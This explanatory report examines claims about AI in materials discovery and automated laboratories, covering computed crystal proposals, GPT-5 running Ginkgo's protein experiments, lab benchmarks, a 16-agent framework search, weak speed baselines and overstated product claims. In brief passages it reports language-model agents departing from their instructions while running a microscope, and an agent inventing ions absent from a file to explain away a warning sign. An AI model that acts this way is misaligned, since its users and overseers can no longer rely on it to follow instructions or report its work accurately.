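The test was hard because the repeating unit has 48 atoms, and common training sets only include crystals with up to 20. The team used versions of the programs trained on larger crystals, but they might still have succeeded with more attempts. The test covered only two closely related compounds, so it can't establish how well the programs would find new structures in general.

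The difficulty lay in proposing the correct structure of GdNiSn₄. DFT places that structure on the convex hull once the calculation includes the compound's magnetism, so it could have passed the usual stability test if a program had proposed it.

Faulty data may have made the task harder. Chemists had earlier assigned LuNiSn₄ the wrong structure, in which some tin atoms were impossibly close together. The Materials Project lists several related compounds with the same wrong structure, and programs trained on such entries can learn the error.

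People rarely find new structure types either. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped 167,500 entries in the experimental database by structural similarity and traced when each group first appeared. Of about 16,600 new formulas, 82.9% joined an existing group. The share of entries that started a new group fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. Dismissing every new composition in a known structure would therefore mean dismissing most human discoveries too.

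The researchers then took only the groups known by 2010 and checked how many other structures fell inside them. These groups included 60.6% of later experimental discoveries, 36.4% of a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures, and 35.8% of theoretical structures from the Materials Project. GNoME's proposals were therefore further from known structures than chemists' discoveries were, but no further than structures from more conventional computation.

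This seems to conflict with Cheetham and Seshadri's ten matches, but the studies used different samples and different tests. Nguyen and colleagues calculated numerical similarity, while Cheetham and Seshadri allowed similar elements to share sites before looking for a match. A structure can also be very different from every known structure because it is unrealistic. GNoME's list includes TbSmF₃₀, a crystal with separate fluorine molecules inside it, which Cheetham and Seshadri consider highly improbable at ordinary pressure.

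GNoME does much better on composition. None of the 5,000 formulas matched one added to the experimental database since 1980, and 96.4% used a combination of elements absent from those entries. But the Florida team's failures suggest that such unfamiliar combinations may be hard to make.

### From a new compound to a useful one

A compound counts as useful when a measured property that matters for some application is competitive with that of existing materials. Measuring it usually requires a purer sample than the A-Lab required. If 40% of a sample is leftover ingredients that block lithium, the sample may conduct lithium badly even if the target compound conducts it well. Leeman and colleagues call the A-Lab's 50% threshold anomalous because chemists looking for new materials normally aim for highly pure samples.

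A material's usefulness also depends on how much of it can be made and at what cost. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, which is enough to build a test device, but a battery factory needs tons. Some of GNoME's proposals combine osmium, palladium and platinum, which a manufacturer might pay for in a thin coating but which are too expensive for a material used by the ton.

Durability can take the longest to establish. A battery that loses 0.1% of its capacity with each charge keeps only 37% after 1,000 charges. A battery that keeps 80% can lose no more than about 0.022% each time. After 20 charges, the two would hold 98% and 99.6% of their capacity, so a short laboratory test might not show which one was fit to sell. Lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material that researchers described in 1980, reached the market in Sony's batteries in 1991.

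Of the three prominent announcements, only MatterGen's included a measured property that a user might want, and a known compound already matched it. None of the three demonstrated large-scale production, an acceptable cost or durability in use.

A useful material doesn't have to be new. Cheetham and Seshadri studied how chemists arrived at major advances such as lithium-ion batteries and found that most came from exploring known compounds. Research on ultrathin materials boomed after the discovery of graphene, but Nguyen and colleagues saw no matching jump in new crystal structures, because researchers were finding new properties in known crystals. Schoop told 404 Media that chemists already had about 50,000 inorganic crystalline compounds and knew the properties of only a fraction of them. A program that searched those compounds for a better battery material would start with candidates chemists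 have already made.

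## From text and computation to laboratory work

Someone has to weigh, heat and measure a sample of a candidate material to find out what it does. Language models can now plan much of this work, and some send instructions directly to laboratory machines. However, they were trained mostly on text, which leaves out much of what happens at the bench.

### What published papers leave out

Experienced battery chemists know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products and which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. They rarely write this knowledge down, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

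Chemists also rarely publish their failures, so a model may propose a compound that several groups have already tried and abandoned. Such failures can be valuable training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did.

Papers also cannot describe the current state of a particular instrument. A pipette may deliver slightly too little liquid, or a furnace may run hotter than its setting. A good experimenter checks for such errors by repeating a measurement whose result is already known.

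Bisht and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems are useful collaborators but are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. A proof checker can find an error in a mathematical proof within seconds, but an attempt to make a material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. They argue that more training on published papers won't fill the gaps in these systems. The gaps may be smaller for a model connected to a laboratory, because the laboratory can record its own failures and instrument readings and give them to the model.

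### One cycle in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI tested such a connection with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in enough detail to separate the model's work from the staff's.

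GPT-5 began each cycle by writing recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells, and samples with known amounts of protein for comparison. A program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, such as those calling for an unavailable ingredient. Ginkgo's software then turned the accepted designs into instructions for the machines, which dispensed the ingredients and kept the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much each well had produced. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notebook entries interpreting them and designed the next plates.

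People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instrument protocols, prepared the cell extract, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. GPT-5's early notebook entries included criticism of large differences between identical wells. In response, staff changed several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell from over 40% to 17%.

The biggest gain came after the third of six rounds, when staff improved the extract and the DNA and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and another group's new paper describing the best recipe so far. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. However, GPT-5 had already suggested several of that recipe's key ingredients before it received the paper, which is good evidence that it had useful chemical knowledge.

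Over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the other group's $698. GPT-5 made few basic errors, with fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates across the six rounds. On one of those plates, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

The 40% saving came partly from choices GPT-5 did not make. Of the $276 saved per gram of protein, $242 came from spending less on extract and DNA, and only $34 came from other ingredients. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of extract and DNA in every reaction, and it used less of each than the earlier recipe. GPT-5's recipe also reduced the cost per gram by producing 27% more protein despite these smaller amounts.

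The comparison also relied on the other group's published figures instead of a side-by-side test. Both figures come from small tubes, where reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates. Ginkgo's staff tested leading recipes in such tubes by hand. Results in the plates predicted results in the tubes imperfectly. Of the six finalists, the recipe that produced the most protein in the plates came fifth in the tubes.

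The researchers then tried one of the leading recipes, which GPT-5 had optimised for one protein, on twelve others. It produced six of them in amounts visible in a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Three measures of a self-driving laboratory

Speed is the easiest measure to report. Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 200 recipes a day on average. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* says that autonomous laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills overnight, a graduate student may get an alert, check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

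A second measure is how many experiments a program needs to reach a target, compared with another method of choosing experiments. If 2% of possible recipes meet the target, random choice will need 50 attempts on average. A program that needs 10 is five times as efficient as random choice, but only 1.2 times as efficient as an expert who would need 12.

Smith and colleagues did not run a random or expert-led search alongside GPT-5's, so their results don't show how efficiently it chose experiments. A direct contest could help show this, and The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest That Pits OpenAI Agents* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, spent months planning one between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models.

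The third measure, the number of results that another laboratory confirms, can stay the same while speed rises. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 works, and the laboratory's test wrongly passes 1% of those that don't. A laboratory that tests 1,000 recipes a day will find about one real success and ten false ones. At 100 recipes a day, it would find a tenth as many of each. If a second laboratory can check only one apparent success a day, it will confirm about one every 11 days in either case, and the faster laboratory will build up a longer queue of unchecked results.

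In this example, better selection or a more accurate test would help, but faster robots would not. Xu and colleagues similarly warn against combining everything into a single score, because a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one would both lower it without showing which part of the system needed repair.

### Language models on real instruments

How well a model answers questions about materials science is a poor guide to how well it runs an instrument. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* tested models on a microscope that maps surfaces with a tiny probe. Models that excelled at the questions performed poorly in the laboratory. Some also departed from their instructions, a behavior the researchers call "sleepwalking".

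A larger test, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), came out in November 2026. It connected seven language models to two automated laboratories. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that the models ran 4,079 real experiments. Some tasks required them to mix solutions to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. With four ingredients, three of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 runs in Singapore met the strict standard. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients met it.

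The models did much better in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 on simulated optimisation tasks and 16.5 on real ones. This resembles the simulation-to-reality gap in robotics, because real equipment added measurement noise and handling errors. A run could get much closer to the target colour and still miss the threshold, so the low scores don't mean that the models learned nothing. DeepTech gives no score for a chemist or a standard optimisation program with the same 12 rounds, so it is unclear how hard the tasks were.

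The researchers also secretly made the pipetting inaccurate partway through some runs. The models reached the target again in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, which had the best optimisation score on real equipment, did not recover in any of its three runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly inferred that something had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and did not recover until the last round. Kimi also detected the inconsistency but attributed it to noise.

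Other tests examine the decisions that surround an experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw data. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra still made elementary mistakes. In one task, it missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

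Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The grading criteria came from what each laboratory actually decided, so a model could lose points for a different but equally sensible plan. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it.

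### Novices with and without a model

A language model can also help a person who does the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, both groups worked on the same biology tasks and could use the internet, but only one could use language models.

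Four of the 77 people with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Models may have helped modestly on individual tasks. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because hand technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

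Models made a clearer difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This contrast alone does not show that the models had the right knowledge and that the bench novices lacked only manual skill.

A later analysis of the bench trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), complicates that explanation. It examined the chat records and notebooks from one task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had followed a workable plan, and 41% of them succeeded, about double the original rate.

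The models had often given wrong advice, so manual skill was not the only obstacle. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so the trial is a better guide to mid-2025 models than to current ones.

### Sixteen agents and one faulty entry

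AI agents can also run a long research project entirely on a computer and still miss an error that a physical sample would expose. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave the same assignment to 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5. Each had up to a week to search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal atoms and carbon-based molecules, for the best one for storing methane. The agents worked by simulation and made no samples.

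The score was the volume of methane a material would release as the pressure fell from 65 to 5.8 bar, divided by the material's volume. Earlier research suggested the best credible materials would score about 190 to 200.

Some agents trained a fast model to select candidates, while others ran rough simulations of as many materials as possible. One reported screening 106 structures and another about 5,000. Eight agents also designed a total of 2,253 hypothetical materials.

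The agents were good at finding valid candidates. Kim separately simulated 2,344 structures that had passed an audit, and the agents had already reported the nine that scored highest. Eleven of the 16 agents reported the best one, which scored 199.4. Each agent was allowed only about 7% of the estimated computation needed to simulate the whole database.

But 15 of the 16 agents named a different material as the overall winner, a copper compound with a score of about 207. The real crystal contains negatively charged ions between its layers, but someone preparing its database entry had removed them along with the solvent, so the simulation treated the empty space as room for methane. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined that entry.

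At least ten agents noted warning signs, such as exposed copper atoms and an unusually low density, but treated them as reasons for the material's excellent performance rather than as signs that the structure might be wrong. One agent calculated that the copper atoms had a total charge of +8, which should have revealed the missing ions, but then balanced the charge with negative groups that were not in the file.

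Kim had required half the agents to pass extra checks. All eight of these agents reproduced their main result from saved files, compared with one of the other eight. Reproducing the result did not help any of them detect the faulty entry, because repeating a calculation on the wrong structure gives the same wrong answer. Adding up the charges in the database entry would have been more useful. Kim's own audit had flagged the entry this way before the agents started.

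The study covers one model and one database, so it doesn't give a general error rate for AI agents. But it shows why agreement among copies of the same model is weak confirmation. All 16 agents shared the same data and simulation method, so a majority vote would have chosen the faulty entry. A chemist who made the real compound would have found the space between its layers occupied.

### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

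Two companies hope automated laboratories can supply data that published papers leave out. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, wants to improve its models with experimental data, including data from failed experiments. DeepTech深科技 reports that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025 and was later in talks for new funding at a valuation of about $7 billion. Lila Sciences launched in March 2025 with $200 million and the more ambitious goal of building "scientific superintelligence".

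The 2016 experiment with failed syntheses suggests that the plan addresses a real gap. But the money raised reflects investors' expectations, not laboratory results. Better evidence would be that training on the company's data lets a model solve a problem it has not seen with fewer experiments, and that another laboratory confirms the results.

### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, there appeared to be strong evidence that AI was already speeding up materials research in industry. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool to different teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered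 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

The study, as described, had a better design than those behind most company claims, with a comparison group, random assignment and outcomes that mattered to a business. But the paper did not name the company, so readers could not check the data with it.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. The paper's 44% figure is therefore not trustworthy evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up discovery.

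### A drug that has to pass outside tests

Drug developers face much stricter requirements. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The molecule, now called rentosertib, began as a computer-generated proposal, much like a predicted crystal. To sell it as a medicine, the company has to make it, test its safety and show regulators that it helps patients.

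Early trials mainly examine safety and dose. In a trial in China published in 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging evidence from people with the disease, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

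Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose of rentosertib, a promising AI-designed drug candidate, in a Phase 3 trial, the stage that tests whether a drug works in a larger group. Rentosertib is not yet a proven treatment, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

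## Why claims run ahead of results, and when they are unlawful

Regulators will not let Insilico sell its drug rentosertib until trials show that it works. No regulator checks a robot video or a list of predicted crystals before it comes out, so its maker decides how much evidence to give. Several reasons could explain why makers claim too much, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Money comes before revenue

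Robot companies need investors' money for years before they have much to sell. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Its planned merger with a listed shell company values it at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times those sales. Agility plans to rent out its next model for about $102,000 a year, so fewer than 18 robots rented for a year would match its 2025 sales. Its value therefore depends far more on what investors expect the robot to do later than on another year of sales.

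Agility has also announced more than $300 million in "committed" orders. GeekWire found in the fine print that the orders depend on Agility reaching certain milestones and come from one unnamed customer, which ordered 1,000 robots on a three-year contract. At the planned rent, 1,000 robots would bring in $306 million over three years, so Agility would reach the announced total only with almost no late deliveries or cancellations.

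State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* puts investment in humanoids at roughly $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. TechSpot cites a McKinsey consultant who puts the 2025 total at about $5 billion. The totals probably differ because they cover different companies. The humanoid maker Figure alone raised more than $1 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion. In August 2026, Unitree raised about $905 million by listing in Shanghai, and its shares closed their first day of trading 460% higher.

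State of AI had predicted that this funding would fade, because humanoids were expensive, hard to install and of uncertain use to customers. It maintains that those doubts may prove right, but investors kept funding humanoids before the doubts were settled.

These figures show that companies receive money before they have results, but not that needing money makes them exaggerate. That explanation is plausible, and Elon Musk, who has predicted "insatiable" demand for humanoids, has a financial interest in that demand. But some people with a similar interest are more cautious. At an industry summit in late 2025, Nicolaus Radford, whose company Persona AI is developing a welding robot, urged his colleagues to keep their timelines realistic.

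### Cheap videos and honest mistakes

Filming twenty attempts at a ten-minute chore takes a little over three hours. Running 1,000 attempts takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks, plus the time to reset the scene. The extra time helps explain why most published robot evaluations are so small, but it is a poor explanation when a company already has the data. Figure, for example, logged its robots' interventions at BMW and published its target for them, but not the total.

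Makers may also believe their own forecasts. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took about 55, although they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Missed dates for Optimus or self-driving cars therefore don't prove dishonesty, even when nearly all the forecasts are too optimistic.

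Some errors come from audiences, who credit a dancing robot with skills it doesn't have, as a Gartner analyst explains in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*. Press offices can contribute too. In a 2014 study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases on health research from British universities. When a release exaggerated the advice that followed from a study, 58% of the news stories about it did the same, compared with 17% when the release did not. Exaggerated releases got little or no extra coverage, so press offices may gain less from exaggerating than they expect.

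### How a weak baseline creates a speed-up

The best measurements of exaggeration in research come from work on solving partial differential equations, a field close to robotics and materials science. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time, and engineers solve them to simulate air, water and heat. Many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster than standard methods. The size of the speed-up depends on which standard method, or baseline, they choose for comparison.

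Suppose a standard solver takes 64 seconds to simulate a flow on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and a neural network produces a less accurate answer in 0.1 seconds. The network is 640 times as fast as that run, but the solver can also produce a less accurate answer in less time by using a coarser grid. A grid of 32 by 32 has 1/64 as many cells, and the solver can typically take time steps eight times as long, so it needs about 1/512 of the time, or 0.125 seconds. If this answer is as accurate as the network's, the network is only 1.25 times as fast, and the remaining factor of 512 comes from accepting lower accuracy.

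The other common mistake is to compare against an inefficient standard method when a much faster one exists. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) checked for both mistakes in 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on equations related to fluids, and found at least one in 60 of them (79%). The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

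McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In the most cited article, the speed-up fell from 1,000 times to seven. In another, a network that had seemed 12 times as fast was actually 35 to 500 times slower. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked well-known articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not a rate for the whole field.

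Researchers also tend to leave out comparisons they lose. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with a random sample of 60 about another type of neural network, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods. In 80% of the articles claiming a faster method, the abstract mentioned how fast the method was or how much computation it needed relative to standard methods, compared with 8% of the articles about the slower type. This is strong evidence of selective reporting, although they acknowledge that other factors could contribute.

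Some weak baselines are honest errors. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) points out that many of these papers come from researchers outside fluid mechanics, who may not know which standard method is fastest. But McGreivy and Hakim found three articles whose abstracts reported a comparison with a weaker baseline, even though the body included one with a stronger baseline. Ignorance can't explain those, because the researchers had already run the better comparison. McGreivy and Hakim also blame incentives, since journals and employers reward positive results, but they did not measure the effect.

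### What later tests found

In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (October 2026), Yang and Wang tested whether the same problem affects software that designs structures. Such software decides where to put material so that, for example, a bracket is as stiff as possible for its weight. They examined one AI design program in four steps.

| Comparison | Speed-up of the AI program |
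|---|---|
| Times published in the original article | 134 |
| Both original programs on the same computer | 78.6 |
| Standard method rewritten to run efficiently | 18.6 |
| Efficient version stopped once its design was as stiff as the AI's | 3.5 |

The AI program was still faster, but most of its apparent advantage came from the way the comparison was made. The last step favours the standard method, because Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after seeing the results. A second AI program was slower than the standard method on all six two-dimensional problems when the two were compared on equally stiff designs. Of six other AI programs, two kept their advantage, one lost part of it, one lost all of it, and two could not be compared fairly.

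Yang and Wang also looked at 28 speed claims in a random sample of articles. Language models classified eight of them (29%) as lacking evidence that the competing designs were equally good, while the researchers counted 11. McGreivy and Hakim's 79% for fluid simulation also includes articles with inefficient baselines, so these lower figures don't show that structural design has a better record.

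Even a fair speed comparison can leave out the computing time needed to build the network. If a team needs 1,000 standard simulations to train a network, the network has to replace more than 1,000 later simulations before it saves any computing time, however fast it is. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a network answers each query 440 times as fast but makes the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. In their own test, a network accurate to within 1% had to answer more than 30,000 queries to make up for the computing time spent building it. A company that runs millions of similar simulations could still save a great deal of computing time.

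### Boasts and false statements

US law distinguishes vague praise from false statements of fact. Lawyers call a boast puffery if it is too vague for any reasonable person to rely on, such as "the most exciting robot ever made". Puffery is generally lawful. A company takes a much greater risk when it makes a claim that anyone can check and whose truth would matter to a reasonable buyer or investor, such as "Our robot folds laundry without human help".

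A literally true statement can also be unlawful if it misleads people by leaving something out. A company doesn't have to publish every failed take, but it could break the law by letting investors believe that a robot worked alone when a person was steering it.

Under the main US rule against securities fraud, the authorities have to show that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, doesn't have to prove intent, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Forecasts have more protection, especially when a listed company adds specific warnings, but a forecast can still be fraudulent if the speaker doesn't believe it.

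Much scientific overstatement falls outside these laws because the researchers aren't selling anything to their readers. The usual remedy is a correction, like the one the A-Lab team published.

### Nikola's rolling truck

The clearest case involving a misleading video is that of Nikola, an American company that released film in January 2018 of its electric truck moving along a road. The truck could not drive under its own power. Nikola had towed it to the top of a gentle slope and let it roll down.

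After the investment firm Hindenburg Research exposed this in September 2020, Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was driving under its own propulsion. It had described the truck as "in motion", which was literally true, but most people who see a truck moving will assume that its motor works.

In December 2021, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over this and other statements, without admitting wrongdoing. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, a month after Nikola filed for bankruptcy. The case shows that the need to impress investors can lead to deception, but not how common this is.

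### Exaggerated AI

The SEC and the FTC have applied the same laws to claims about AI. Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants, said that its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. The SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. It settled the case in January 2025 without a fine, partly because Presto had cooperated.

In another case, the FTC alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests on general text. The detector's model was trained on academic writing, and the low score was partly due to its failure to transfer to other kinds of text. In a third case, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools. One school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used to stab another student. Evolv agreed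 to let some schools cancel their contracts. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were unlawful.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving in 2016 as names for systems that steer and brake but need constant driver supervision. In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla's use of both names was misleading and broke state law. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the administrative law judge in the case wrote that the Autopilot name followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

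The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV dropped the proposed suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name Autopilot. By February 2026 Tesla had complied and so avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to make clear that drivers must supervise the system.

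Tesla disputes the finding and has pointed out that no customer came forward in the case to complain, Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports. The company had earlier argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla sued to overturn the ruling in February 2026, just after changing its marketing, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

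Customers have had more difficulty than the DMV in challenging Tesla's claims. Some Californians are suing over a more specific claim, that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. A federal judge let thousands of buyers sue together, but an appeals court reversed this on October 16, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court held that the buyers could not show they had all seen the statement. It did not decide whether the statement was false, and the buyers have asked a larger panel of the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Even a false claim can be hard for customers to challenge if they can't sue together, because few would sue alone over the price of one software package.

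### China's limits on advertising

Chinese authorities changed the wording of carmakers' advertisements across the whole industry at once, whereas the California case took years. In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed seconds after its driver-assistance system had been steering. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems could do and to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements.

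In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, noting that the country had more than 150 makers and that many of their products were nearly identical. The warning did not prohibit anything, and investors were still eager to buy Unitree's shares nine months later.

### Who gets hurt

Driver assistance provides the best evidence that people trust machines too much. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. The institute gave them the names of driver-assistance systems without saying which companies made them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name.

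The institute later surveyed users of such systems and found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those with Autopilot were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a more modest name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. A system's design can therefore encourage too much trust even when its name doesn't.

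The consequences can be fatal. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator finished an investigation of Autopilot that identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The regulator mainly blamed Tesla's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, but added that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. Families have also sued, and Tesla settled one case in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026).

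Exaggeration can also direct money to weak projects. Nikola's investors lost money, but the total waste from exaggeration is much harder to measure because nobody knows what investors would otherwise have funded. China's planning agency feared that copycat humanoid robots would leave less room for real research.

Researchers who report their results honestly can suffer too. Their smaller gains look less impressive beside inflated ones, and readers who learn how common weak baselines are may distrust even the sound articles in the field.

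By 1973, a University of Edinburgh robot called Freddy could pick out wooden parts from a heap and assemble a toy car. That year the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government cut funding for the field, including the work on Freddy. The broken promises may have contributed to the cut, but they were probably not the only reason, because Lighthill had other objections to robotics.

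### The case for optimism

Some overstatement may be necessary for progress. No company could have paid for today's humanoids out of sales. Agility spent about $111 million on its operations in 2025, more than 60 times its revenue, and investors who insisted on proven demand would never have funded it. Investors' money also pays for the trials and training data that make robots more reliable. Similarly, most of the self-driving car industry's forecasts were wrong, but the investment they attracted helped pay for the robotaxis now in service.

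This is a good argument for setting ambitious goals and making risky investments, but a much weaker one for making false statements about what a machine can already do. Suppose a robot company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $20 billion. Its expected value is $2 billion, so investors who know the odds could sensibly invest $1 billion. If the real chance is 2%, the expected value is only $400 million, and the company can raise $1 billion only by misleading investors.

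Drug developers show that companies can be candid about the risk of failure and still raise money. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Investors know this and still put billions of dollars into new drugs every year.

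## Whether the gap will close

How much an investor should pay for a robot company depends largely on when its machines will do what it promises. Optimists think most of today's claims are premature but will come true. Sceptics think turning a good demonstration into a dependable product usually takes a decade or more.

### The case that the claims are early

Physical Intelligence, Generalist and Skild AI are all betting that robots will improve in much the way that language models did. The optimistic case has three premises:

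1. A robot learns a new task better if its model has already trained on a wide range of other data.
2. This data is getting cheaper, so the models will keep improving.
3. Robots have done supposedly very hard tasks within months of someone proposing them, so many of the remaining tasks will fall soon too.

The evidence for broad training is strong. Epoch AI points out that during the last decade, adapting broadly trained language models overtook building a new model for each task. Robotics now seems to be making the same change. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a broadly trained model. In the Toyota Research Institute's trials, such a model matched or beat single-task policies on nearly every task.

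But the better method may not be good enough. Companies still add training on each hard task to get their best results. The tasks robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking, are simpler, and purpose-built systems work well for them.

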